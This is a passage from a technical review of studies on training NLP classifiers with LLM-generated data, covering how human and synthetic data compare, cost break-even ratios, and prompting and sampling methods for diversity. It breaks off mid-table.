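WANLI and General-NLI each differed from MNLI in several ways at once, so those comparisons can't show how much of the effect came from replacing human writers. Researchers can isolate this better by holding the task and the number of training examples fixed while gradually raising the generated share. Ashok and May (2024) did this for eight datasets in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*. Performance fell only slightly as most of the human examples were replaced, then fell sharply when the last few were.

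### The first 90% and the last 10%

Four of the datasets test fact verification, in which a model decides whether an evidence text supports a claim. This is NLI with two labels instead of three. The four are WANLI, FEVER (Wikipedia), SciFact (scientific abstracts) and FACTIFY (news). Another four datasets test question answering on passages. They are ROPES (cause and effect), CoQA (general passages), QAConv (emails and panel discussions) and FairyTaleQA (children's stories).

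For each human example, GPT-3.5 received the same evidence text and three random human examples from the training set, and wrote a new claim or a new question and answer. When it chose the labels itself, about 90% of its claims were true, compared with 33–60% in the human datasets, so the researchers specified the label in each prompt. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on each mixture of human and generated examples and tested it on human-written examples. The table shows the question-answering results in BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the word sequences in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

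| Generated share | CoQA | FairyTaleQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| 25% | 44.1 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 67.2 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 63.1 |
| 75% | 46.4 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 67.4 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 18.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 62.1 |

Replacing 90% of the human examples with generated ones lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and the ROPES score rose by 4. Differences of a few points mean little here, since the CoQA score fell by 9 points when 50% of the examples were generated and recovered most of that loss at 75%. Replacing the last 10% lowered scores by between 4.6 and 26 points. Ashok and May report small losses up to 90% and large losses beyond it on almost all of the eight datasets.

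To examine the steep part, they trained on 5,000 examples (500 for SciFact), with 5%, 2.5% or none of them human. Averaged over three runs, using 125 human examples instead of none raised BLEU by 2 points on QAConv, 9 on FairyTaleQA, 10 on ROPES and 19 on CoQA. Fact verification also improved. The gain persisted when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, and when Mistral-7B replaced Llama. With only 1,000 examples, 25 of them human, the results were much less stable.

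In question answering, the 125 examples may mostly teach the expected form of an answer. Generated answers tended to be longer than human ones. When the CoQA training set went from 90% to 100% generated, exactly correct answers fell from 36.2% to 13.6%. But one of the paper's two looser measures, which accept an answer that partly matches the reference, stayed at 58.2%. The model had apparently kept much of its ability to find the answer but gave it at the wrong length. Answer length can't explain the losses in fact verification, where the model only chooses between two labels. There, the human examples may show how annotators separate supported claims from unsupported ones. Ashok and May looked for a pattern in the errors of both kinds of model but didn't find one.

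Even the fully generated training set depended on human data, because the prompts drew their examples from the whole human training set. A developer with only three human examples might get less varied output, although a variant with three fixed examples per dataset showed the same trend.

Generated claims had fewer duplicates than human ones in both FACTIFY and FEVER, but training on them alone gave worse results. In FACTIFY, 14.9% of the human claims were duplicates, compared with 0.3% of the generated ones, and the figures for FEVER were 20.3% and 5.5%. Generated claims also contained more wording copied from the evidence, while people rephrased it, so a model trained on generated claims gets less practice at recognizing the same meaning in different words. Generated questions covered more varied parts of each passage, while the answers to human questions mostly lay near its start. This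 variety doesn't help on a test set where the answers also mostly lie near the start.

### Conflicting results on other datasets

Human training examples might have an unfair advantage if the test set shares their artifacts. To check, Ashok and May trained Llama on two fact-verification datasets and tested it on a third.

| Generated share | Accuracy on WANLI | Accuracy on FEVER | Accuracy on SciFact |
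|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 71.8% |
| 25% | 67.6% | 80.6% | 69.8% |
| 50% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 69.8% |
| 75% | 64.8% | 78.9% | 66.4% |
| 100% | 64.4% | 76.0% | 64.4% |

Accuracy still fell as the generated share rose, by 5.6 to 7.4 points in total, so shared artifacts don't explain the human advantage. But the steep final drop disappeared. Going from 75% to 100% generated data lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.9 points, about as much as going from 0% to 25%. Ashok and May conclude that a few human examples have an outsized effect only when they come from the same source as the test set. This supports the idea that those examples mostly teach one dataset's conventions. Keeping 2.5% human data should therefore improve robustness much less than in-distribution accuracy.

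The experiment also could not test whether generated data helps by covering more domains, because GPT-3.5 wrote its examples about the same evidence texts as the human writers. General-NLI, by contrast, covered 38 domains. The experiment does show that GPT-3.5 wrote less useful claims than people about a given text. The "human" share of WANLI is also mostly text that GPT-3 wrote and people labeled.

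Lee, Pujara and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators*, reached the opposite conclusion about robustness with a model from the same GPT-3.5 family. They gave the model one human example, asked for five new ones in the same format, and then used its output as the examples in later prompts. They repeated this until the generated set was as large as the human dataset, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on either the human or the generated set.

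The experiments compared four ways of choosing the next example to imitate. The "tree" strategy imitates every generated example to produce a further batch, which keeps the data close to the original example. The "random" strategy imitates one example from each batch to produce the next. The table compares both strategies with human data when the test set comes from a different dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | Human | Tree | Random |
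|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | WinoGrande | 52.1% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| WinoGrande | PIQA | 44.7% | 49.6% | 49.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | RiddleSense | 41.5% | 40.1% | 38.5% |
| RiddleSense | CommonsenseQA | 40.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| BoolQ | PubMedQA | 62.8% | 64.6% | 59.0% |
| PubMedQA | BoolQ | 58.7% | 61.3% | 55.8% |
| PubMedQA | BioASQ | 67.1% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| BioASQ | PubMedQA | 56.2% | 66.0% | 59.4% |
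| StrategyQA | CREAK | 49.3% | 57.7% | 49.3% |
| CREAK | StrategyQA | 48.7% | 54.8% | 48.7% |

(The published headings for the two pairings of PubMedQA and BioASQ appear to be swapped. A score of 81.4% is possible on BioASQ's 140 test questions but not on PubMedQA's 500.)

The paper compares the human score with the best of the four strategies, which beats human data in nine of the ten tests. Choosing the best strategy after seeing the test scores favours generated data. The tree strategy alone beats human data in eight tests and is 4.7 points better on average. The random strategy does better in three tests and worse in five, and is 0.3 points worse on average. The benefit depended on how the researchers steered the generator. The reported gain of "up to 17.5%" is relative to the score with generated data, and amounts to 14.3 points, or 20 of the 140 BioASQ questions.

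The human baseline was also weak. On the first two tests and the last two, which offer two possible answers, classifiers trained on human data scored between 44.7% and 52.1%, no better than guessing. On CREAK, human data and three of the four strategies gave the same score, as would happen if those classifiers gave the same answer to every question. On PIQA, generated data only raised the score to chance. The gains on the two biomedical tests are more convincing. The human training sets for these tests were small (450 examples for PubMedQA and 670 for BioASQ), and on PubMedQA the generated data also did better in-distribution (61.6% against 55.2%). On CommonsenseQA, which had 8,500 human examples, human data did far better in-distribution (68.2% against 48.5%).

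Several differences in design may explain the conflict.

| | Ashok and May | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Llama-3-8B | RoBERTa-large |
| Human examples behind the generated ones | the whole training set, three per prompt | one |
| Source of the passages | human datasets | the generator |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy with human data | 70–83% | 41–67% |

The last row probably matters most. Ashok and May's human data carried over well to new datasets, so replacing it removed something useful, while the human data in Lee and colleagues' tests carried over poorly and was easier to improve on. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the quality or size of the human dataset. Ashok and May's result is the better guide for a developer with thousands of good human examples. Lee and colleagues' 2023 study is more relevant to a developer with a few hundred examples in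 a specialized field, although its gains come from single scores on small test sets.

### What a human example is worth

Generated examples can be less useful and still be the better purchase, because they are cheaper. To estimate the exchange rate, Ashok and May trained models on generated datasets of different sizes *x* and fitted the scores with the curve

$$y=a_0+a_1\ln x$$

They then added 200 human examples to each generated dataset and measured the new score *y*\*. The curve gives the size of the purely generated dataset that would have reached the same score:

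$$x^*=\exp\left(\frac{y^*-a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

On WANLI, matching the 200 human examples took 17,671 additional generated ones on average. If a human example costs *p_h* and a generated one *p_g*, the human examples are the cheaper way to reach that score when

$$200\,p_h < 17{,}671\,p_g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p_h}{p_g}<88$$

A human example is therefore worth buying if it costs less than about 88 times as much as a generated one. Ashok and May state this condition backwards, with the generated example as the more expensive one, and give the ratio as 73, which doesn't match their average.

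The break-even ratio varies widely. For WANLI, the middle half of the estimates runs from 49 to 115. On FEVER, where accuracy soon stopped improving with any kind of data, the average is 6. On FairyTaleQA, the median estimate is 185 and the average is 1,410. Estimates can be this extreme because *x*\* grows exponentially with the score, so a small error in the score causes a large error in the number of examples.

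The ratio also depends on how much generated data the developer already has. If 200 human examples raise the score by Δ, the number of additional generated examples needed to match them is

$$x\left(e^{\Delta/a_1}-1\right)$$

To get the same Δ, a developer who starts with 5,000 generated examples must add five times as many as one who starts with 1,000. Human examples are therefore a better purchase once a developer has a large generated dataset.

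Three studies give prices to compare with the break-even ratio. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for preference pairs, in which someone marks the better of two answers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives them for hate-speech labels on TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) for sentiment labels, with three people labelling each example.

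| Work | Human price | Model price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30 | $0.010–0.019, open models | 67–127 |
| Hate-speech labels (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | $0.083 | $0.001, GPT-5.2 | 77 |
| Sentiment labels (*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*) | about $0.55 | $0.0025, self-hosted model | about 220 |
| The same labels | about $0.55 | $0.36, GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.5 |

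Most of these ratios lie near or above 88, so the cheaper source for a task like WANLI depends on the generator. The most expensive model costs almost as much as people. This answer is rough because it combines 2026 prices with an exchange rate from 2024, and a stronger generator may write more useful examples than GPT-3.5 did, which would lower the break-even ratio. The answer is clearer at GPT-3.5's price. Lee and colleagues paid $1.73 for 8,500 examples in June 2023. At that rate, 17,671 examples cost $3.60, and 200 human examples would have to cost less than 2 cents each to match that.

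These calculations concern in-distribution accuracy. The break-even ratio for robustness is probably lower, which favours generated data, because a few human examples had no outsized effect in Ashok and May's out-of-distribution tests. Ashok and May didn't measure this ratio.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and generated preference pairs by spending equal amounts on each. They used the pairs to train language models to write helpful answers and summaries, and another model judged the results. At budgets from $100 to $1,000, generated pairs did as well as human ones or better. Human pairs caught up only when the researchers spent $13,000 on them, and only on helpfulness. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources almost never beat using the better source alone. The study is weak evidence about classifiers, because the researchers trained models to write, and a language model that judges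 writing may favour generated text.

### Tasks where replacement costs more

*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that replacing all human data with generated data reduced performance slightly on objective tasks and greatly on subjective ones. The researchers ranked ten tasks by objectivity, based on the judgments of 54 crowdworkers who compared the tasks in pairs. GPT-3.5 wrote 3,000 examples per label, either from instructions alone or with a few human examples in the prompt. The table gives BERT's macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall for each label and averages over the labels. The training sets were the same size.

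| Task, from least to most subjective | Human | Generated from instructions | Generated with human examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relation between two entities | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film-review sentiment | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotion on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
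| Emotion in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Financial sentiment | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Classifiers trained on data generated from instructions alone scored lower than those trained on human data, by an average of 5.5 points on the four most objective tasks and 27.4 on the other six. Adding human examples to the prompt reduced these gaps to 3.9 and 10.8 points. On the irony task, however, classifiers trained on data generated from human examples scored 9 points higher than those trained on the human data. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are well suited to writing ironic tweets because the task is informal and creative.

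They found the same tendency within tasks. They collected several new labels for each test item, and for most tasks the classifier trained on generated data did better on the items where people agreed. Classifiers trained on human data showed this pattern too, but less strongly.

Part of the gap on subjective tasks may come from shortcuts in the human datasets. The new labels for the humour items agreed barely more often than chance, yet the classifier trained on human data matched the original labels 97% of the time. It could have done this by relying on surface cues that separate the jokes from the other texts in that dataset. Generated jokes would lack those cues, so a classifier trained on them would score lower without necessarily being worse at recognizing humour. Only an out-of-distribution test could show whether it was worse, and Li and colleagues tested within each dataset.

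Even a modest loss can matter in de-identification, the task of finding every name, date, address or other identifier in a medical record so that someone can remove it. Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, had a language model write veterinary notes with placeholders, filled these with invented identifiers and trained PetBERT, an encoder for veterinary text, on a fixed number of notes. When the share of real notes fell from 100% to 5%, the F1 score for finding identifiers fell from 0.847 to 0.820. But the share of test notes with at least one missed identifier rose from 3.64% to 5.45%, about 68 more notes in a test set of 3,750. Only 1,085 of the test notes contain any identifier, so the failure rate among them rose from roughly 13% to 19%.

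The loss grew steadily from the first replacement, unlike in Ashok and May's in-distribution results. The generated notes had a median length of 36 words, compared with 57 for the real ones. Every generated note with an identifier included a person's name, while about a quarter of the real notes with an identifier did not include a name. No generated note repeated an identifier, but about 15% of the real ones did.

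Adding generated notes to all the real ones reduced the share of notes with a missed identifier from 6.32% to 4.02%. But when the number of epochs is fixed, a larger training set also means more training steps. When Brundage trained every model for the same number of steps, repeating the real notes as needed, the share was 3.50% with real notes alone and 3.43% with an even mixture of real and generated notes. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

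The same control removed most of an apparent gain in patent classification. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) used 165 real patents and 64 labels. Adding examples generated by open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters raised the F1 score from 0.120 to 0.702. Repeating the 165 real patents until the training set was equally large gave 0.678, so the new text accounted for only 0.024 of the gain. Without this control, a study can credit generated text with gains that come from longer training. At a fixed total size, a mixture with 20–30% real data did best, and generated data alone did very badly. This fits the theoretical result that generated data should get some weight when real examples are scarce.

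### Small classifiers compared with the generator itself

Even where generated data is a good substitute for human data, a developer could prompt the generator to label each text instead of training a classifier. But in the multilingual study by Pecher and colleagues, small classifiers often beat Llama-3 and needed little data to do so. About 50 generated examples were usually enough for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, to match the model that generated them, though in English and German it needed 100 to 150 to outperform that model reliably.

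The encoder's advantage over the generator depended on the task as well as the language. On sentiment, the encoder never beat the generator. The largest gains came from classifying requests to a voice assistant into ten intents, up to 40 points in low-resource languages and 30 in English and German. A language model can probably recognize praise in most languages, but the boundaries between ten similar intents are hard to infer from their names, so the human examples in the generation prompt may have mattered most for that task. On English sarcasm, the encoder beat the generator by 12 points of F1, and human examples added as much as 4 more.

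With more than roughly 100 training examples, classifiers trained on human examples did better than those trained on generated ones. With 400, the gap was up to 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 in English and German. Training on generated examples also failed more often, and some runs ended below chance. Larger sets sometimes gave worse results than smaller ones.

*Text Classification in the LLM Era* covers four tasks in eight languages and reports similar results with a stronger generator. On sentiment in tweets, prompting GPT-4 beat even a classifier trained on all the human data. On the other three tasks, a logistic regression trained on text from GPT-4 and two small open models did at least as well as prompting the open models. It beat prompting GPT-4 on only one task, sorting voice-assistant commands into 18 categories.

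Collecting a few human labels was often a better use of effort. Fine-tuning a small model on ten human examples per label, with a method designed for small samples, beat prompting GPT-4 by more than 5 points on two tasks and roughly matched it on a third. Ten examples per label comes to 180 labelled examples for the task with 18 categories.

In both studies, the test texts came from the same datasets as the human examples. The classifier's advantage may not hold on texts from other sources, since prompting beat fine-tuning on the out-of-distribution NLI sets that Stacey and colleagues used.

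## Experiments that vary the diversity of generated examples

The replacement studies mostly did not control how varied the generated data was. Researchers can control this by changing how they prompt or sample the generator. They keep the task and the classifier fixed and measure the trained model's performance. Most of these experiments tested in-distribution, on held-out examples from the human dataset that defined the task, so they are weak evidence about robustness.

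The table shows the main prompting methods, adapted to one request: articles for the "federal budget" class of a news classifier.

| Method | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | Write a news article about the federal budget. |
| Attributes | Write a news article about the federal budget. Focus on defence spending, use 30 to 80 words, write it as an opinion piece and set it in Africa. |
| Topic list | Write a news article about the federal budget that deals with school meals. (The next prompt names another topic.) |
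| Few-shot seeding | Here are three articles about the federal budget: … Write another one. |
| Set of answers | Write five different news articles about the federal budget. |
| Set with probabilities | Write five news articles about the federal budget and give the probability of each. Include only articles with a probability below 0.10. |

A developer can also keep the plain prompt and change how the generator samples words, or send the same prompt to several generators.

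### Attributes, topics and seed examples

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, tested attribute prompting on four datasets that sort texts into 23 to 50 topics. They asked GPT-3.5 which properties of a text matter for its topic and chose the best suggestions by hand. For news, these were subtopic, length, writing style and location. Each prompt combined randomly chosen values of these properties. Some suggested subtopics fitted two classes. For example, the effect of tariffs on manufacturers belongs under both "economy" and "international business". They had GPT-3.5 compare each subtopic with the five most similar classes, and deleted the ambiguous subtopics.

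They trained BERT on as many generated examples as the human dataset contained and measured in-distribution accuracy.

| Training data | New York Times | Amazon | Reddit | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 75.5% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 42.9% |
| Attributes, ambiguous values kept | 80.4% | 61.7% | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| Attributes, ambiguous values deleted | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.3% | 49.0% |
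| Human examples | 83.8% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 67.6% |

Attributes alone added 3.0 to 7.7 points. Deleting ambiguous attribute values, which mainly makes the labels more accurate, added another 0.9 to 4.4 points. On two datasets, this helped as much as the attributes did. Classifiers trained on the best generated data still scored 16 to 21 points below those trained on human data, except on news.

To test whether variety caused the gain, the researchers held one attribute at a single value and left the others random. Most of these restrictions lowered accuracy. A prompt that combined the best-performing value of every attribute also did significantly worse than random combinations. Prompts with varied attributes matched the plain prompt's accuracy at 5% of its cost.

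Generated examples can be usefully varied without matching the human data, as the location attribute shows. A classifier estimated that 68% of the articles from the plain prompt were about North America and 0.7% about Africa. The human articles also leaned heavily towards North America. Attribute prompts spread the articles more evenly across the continents, so their locations matched the test distribution less closely, but accuracy still rose. A test on news from other regions would show whether the balance also makes the classifier more robust.

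*Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting methods on six tasks, again testing in-distribution. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 examples per task from a bare task description, from the description plus one of 500 generated topics, or from the description plus one, three or five human examples drawn from a pool of 100. RoBERTa did worst on four of the six tasks when trained on examples from the bare description. Prompts with a topic and prompts with one human example gave the two best results on every task except product reviews.

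These differences shrank when the researchers added the 100 human examples to the training set. Topic lists then did best on three tasks and few-shot seeding on two. Variety in the generated data apparently matters less once the training set includes a few human examples, which fits Ashok and May's finding that the first few human examples have an outsized effect in-distribution.

The pattern reversed on BoolQ, a task of answering yes/no questions about a passage. The bare description gave the most repetitive data but produced the best classifier. Li, Bonatti and colleagues noticed that the other methods produced many questions with words such as "only" or "significant" that hint at the answer "no", for example "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?" They suspected that RoBERTa had learned to rely on these words without using the passage, so they had the language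 model reword the questions as web searches.

| Prompt | Questions with hint words | F1 | Hint words after rewording | F1 after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 11 | 0.71 | not reworded | not reworded |
| Topic list | 230 | 0.19 | 208 | 0.77 |
| One example | 131 | 0.38 | 74 | 0.74 |
| Three examples | 90 | 0.55 | 30 | 0.51 |
| Five examples | 57 | 0.53 | 28 | 0.48 |

Rewording raised the topic-list classifier's F1 from 0.19 to 0.77, the same as training on 1,000 human examples. Removing hint words can't fully explain the gain, because rewording removed only a tenth of them from the topic-list data but two thirds from the three-example data, where F1 fell slightly. Rewording must have changed something else, perhaps the general phrasing of the questions. Before rewording, the most varied prompts produced the worst training data.

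### Sampling settings and label accuracy

A language model gives each possible next token a probability *p*. *Temperature* *T* changes these probabilities before the model samples. The sampler raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives a new probability *q*:

$$q\;\propto\;p^{1/T}$$

If one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, a temperature of 1.3 raises the second to 0.16, and a temperature of 0.3 lowers it to below 0.001.

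*Logit suppression* lowers the scores of tokens that the generator has already used often. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, updated these penalties after every batch. They lowered the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens so far, each by 7.5 times its percentage share of the output, up to a limit of 7.5. A token that makes up 0.4% of the output loses 3 points, which divides its odds by about 20. A token that makes up 1% or more loses 7.5 points, which divides its odds by about 1,800.

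Chung and colleagues tested high-temperature sampling and logit suppression on eight classification tasks. They prompted GPT-3 with a type of text and a label, such as a film review with positive sentiment. They then trained BERT on about 5,600 generated examples per task and tested it in-distribution. Both methods made the examples more varied but the labels less accurate, and logit suppression had the larger effect on variety and accuracy. Each method on its own gave a better classifier than low-temperature sampling, but combining them was no better than using high temperature alone.

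The effects varied by task. GPT-3 was no better than chance at writing grammatical or ungrammatical sentences on request, so extra variety was almost useless on that task. For classifying emotions in tweets, a temperature of 1.3 produced less varied data than 0.7 did, because about 3,000 of the 5,600 tweets began with "I'm so". Yu and colleagues found that raising the temperature of their plain prompt didn't help significantly.

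Chung and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, which raised accuracy by 14.4 points when they used both methods. With corrected labels, using both methods gave accuracy 17.8 points higher than low-temperature sampling, compared with 9.4 points higher with GPT-3's intended labels. These figures imply that correcting the labels of the low-temperature data raised accuracy by 6.0 points.

| Gain in accuracy over the baseline | Intended labels | Corrected labels |
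|---|---|---|
| Low temperature, no suppression | baseline | +6.0 points |
| High temperature and suppression | +9.4 points | +23.8 points |

Variety and accurate labels therefore help more together than separately. This is probably because the classifier learns something new from unusual examples, which are also the ones the generator mislabels most often.

Checking every label would remove much of the saving from generated data, so the researchers also tried correcting 90, 180 or 270 labels and training simple classifiers on them to relabel the rest. On average over the eight tasks, a BERT classifier trained on the most varied data with 180 corrections outperformed GPT-3 prompted with solved examples. Tasks with many classes gained most only when the researchers corrected every label. Removing examples that fitted no label, such as a film title in place of a review, didn't reliably help.

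The corrected labels in this experiment came from models, not people. A BERT classifier trained on human examples supplied them for seven tasks, and GPT-3 supplied them for the eighth. Some of the 14.4 points may therefore come from adopting the conventions of the human dataset, which the test set shares. People who correct labels without knowing those conventions might recover less.

Yu and colleagues concluded that a lack of variety limits generated data more than wrong labels do. They tried three earlier methods that reduce the influence of wrong labels during training. With plain prompts, these methods changed accuracy on news and Amazon reviews by −3.0 to +1.6 points. Adding attributes to the prompts, with the same methods, raised accuracy by 3.9 to 9.6 points. But these methods only give doubtful examples less weight, and they can't detect mistakes that the generator makes consistently.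 Chung and colleagues' gains came from replacing the labels, so the two results are compatible.

### Asking for several examples at once

A model that writes one example per prompt doesn't have its earlier examples in context, but if the prompt asks for five, it can make each one differ from those before it. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that asking for multiple examples per prompt raised F1 by 6 to 43.8 points across its classification tasks.

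In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked the model to state a probability for each answer. They argue that asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for jokes with probabilities produces the range of jokes the model learned in pre-training. On poems, diversity, measured as average embedding distance, was 45% for a pre-trained model. After preference training, it was 11% with direct prompting and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling.

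They also tested what a model learns from the more varied data, although the task was solving mathematics problems, not classification. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote sets of 1,000 competition problems, another model wrote the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on each set. The average accuracy on three standard mathematics tests was:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy |
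|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| One problem per prompt | 30.6% |
| Five problems per prompt | 34.3% |
| Five problems per prompt, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, continued over several turns | 37.5% |

Fine-tuning on problems written one at a time made the models worse. Asking for five at a time gained 3.7 points, and adding probabilities gained another 1.8, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the simpler change of asking for five at a time.

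A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. It measured the share of valid answers to simple questions that a model could list. With a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o listed 92.8% when asked for all valid answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A developer who already requests examples in batches may therefore gain little from Verbalized Sampling.

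The evidence that mixing generators helps is weaker. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* trained classifiers on text from GPT-4, Aya-Expanse and Qwen2.5, separately and together, and tested them in-distribution. No generator was best on every task. Classifiers trained on GPT-4's data were 53% accurate on voice-assistant intents, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5's, but Qwen2.5's data was slightly better for tweets. Classifiers trained on all three sources did best, but they had three times as many examples, so the larger training set alone could explain the gain.

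### Variety and distance from the target distribution

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025, *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*) controlled variety directly. For question answering about long texts, they replaced some of the generated questions, from none to many, with paraphrases of one another. For completing five-sentence stories, they changed how many seed topics the prompts drew on. They made seven datasets per task, from least to most varied, and fine-tuned language models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on each. They measured loss on human test examples from the same source, so the experiments tested in-distribution text generation, not classification.

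More variety reduced the loss on both tasks, but models trained on generated data always did worse than those trained on the same amount of human data. For stories, they did worse even when the generated set was more varied than the human one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a shift away from the human distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between generated and human texts was at most 0.011 for question answering and at least 2.45 for stories.

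The results support the claim that variety doesn't make up for such a shift. They are weaker evidence that the shift caused the loss, because no experiment changed the shift while holding variety constant. The most varied stories also diverged the most from the human ones (3.02), yet they were better training data than the less varied stories.

The shift mattered more when the researchers added generated data to a small human set. Adding generated question–answer pairs to about 2,200 human ones reduced the loss, although the 1-billion-parameter model's loss rose again once about 80% of the data was generated. The less varied sets helped more, especially for that model. When the researchers started with 2,000 human stories, the loss rose as the generated share grew, even though the mixture became more varied at first. These results fit the theory that generated data reduces the error from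 having few examples but adds its own bias.

A developer could try to remove the shift by fine-tuning the generator to give each answer as often as people do, as Skobelev and colleagues did with surveys. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B on the distribution of people's answers to opinion polls. On unseen questions, the average distance between the model's distribution and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The best single temperature reduced it only to 0.17. Temperature can flatten a distribution but can't change the order of the answers, so it can't correct a model whose most likely answer is one that few people give.

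The open-ended task was harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, and 100 people's answers to each. Before fine-tuning, the model gave none of these people's answers for about 30% of the questions. After fine-tuning, this share fell to 20% on unseen questions and 10% on the training questions.

Training on one topic helped more with closely related topics. For example, training on politics would be expected to help with questions about trust in institutions. The model trained on *Family Feud* also lost some of its ability to write creatively. A developer who aligns a generator on one topic therefore can't rely on it to match human proportions when it writes about others, and alignment might reduce the variety of longer texts. Jo didn't train a classifier on the output, so the effect of the better match on accuracy is untested.

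### Which kind of variety helps

The evidence for varying the wording is the weakest. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (Cegin, Pecher et al., 2024) had five language models paraphrase human-written examples from six datasets. With the "taboo" prompt, the models were told not to use three characteristic words. With the "hints" prompt, they were shown the three earlier paraphrases of the same sentence that differed most from the others.

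Forbidding words increased vocabulary in all 30 combinations of generator and dataset, but only by about 2–10%, which was not statistically significant. Classifiers trained on these texts were not consistently better than those trained on ordinary paraphrases. The hints increased vocabulary in only 9 of the 30 combinations, but they improved a classifier based on Mistral-7B in 25, 14 of them significantly. For BERT, only 3 of the improvements were significant. These tests were in-distribution, and the training sets had only about 200 to 700 examples. Ashok and May similarly found that generated claims had fewer duplicates than human ones but gave worse classifiers.

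Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, provide the main out-of-distribution evidence. They measured variety by what each example would teach a model. The *gradient* of an example's loss is the list of changes to the model's weights that would alter the loss fastest. If training on an example *z* changes the weights from *θ* to *θ′*, the loss on another example *z′* falls by an amount roughly proportional to the product of their gradients:

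$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\;\propto\;\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

Training on two examples with similar gradients has much the same effect on a model, even if the examples are about different topics. For example, an NLI pair in which a judge and an actor swap roles and one in which a doctor and a lawyer swap roles might have similar gradients but very different embeddings. The researchers computed the Vendi score from gradients in a small language model instead of from embeddings, and called this version G-Vendi.

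One experiment tested how well three measures of variety predict a classifier's out-of-distribution performance. Qwen2.5-72B wrote 1.5 million NLI pairs in imitation of WANLI, from which subsets of 10,000 or 50,000 pairs that differed in variety were drawn. A DeBERTa classifier was trained on each subset and tested on seven out-of-distribution sets, including HANS and ANLI. Together with a similar experiment in mathematics, this took 300 training runs. The rank correlation with out-of-distribution performance was 0.89 for G-Vendi, 0.84 for the Vendi score on embeddings, and 0.66 for a measure based on word pairs. Differences in quality probably don't explain these correlations, because all the subsets came from the same generator and prompt.

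The mathematics experiment also included in-distribution tests, where variety mattered less and the number of examples mattered more. On out-of-distribution tests, training on 10,000 varied examples often worked better than training on 100,000 less varied ones. If classifiers behave the same way, the in-distribution studies in this section underestimate how much variety contributes to robustness.

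Another mathematics experiment compared variety of reasoning with variety of topic and phrasing. The researchers used *personas*, descriptions of imaginary people for whom the model writes. They generated one set of 100,000 problems from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, and a second set of the same size from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. With 50,000 training problems, models trained on the first set reached 63% of a reference model's out-of-distribution performance, compared with 42% for the second set, although the second set had a slightly higher embedding-based diversity score. The first set also drew on 100 times as many existing problems, so it may have gained from covering more mathematics as well as more kinds of reasoning.

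Jung and colleagues then used gradients to steer generation. They grouped the existing examples by gradient, had the generator write new ones, and kept only those that fell into the smallest groups. The resulting NLI dataset, PrismNLI, has 515,000 pairs, and the generator labelled all of them. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy after training on PrismNLI and on older datasets.

| Training data | HANS | ANLI, round 1 | ANLI, round 3 | Average of eight OOD sets |
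|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 78.5% | 60.1% | 42.6% | 61.5% |
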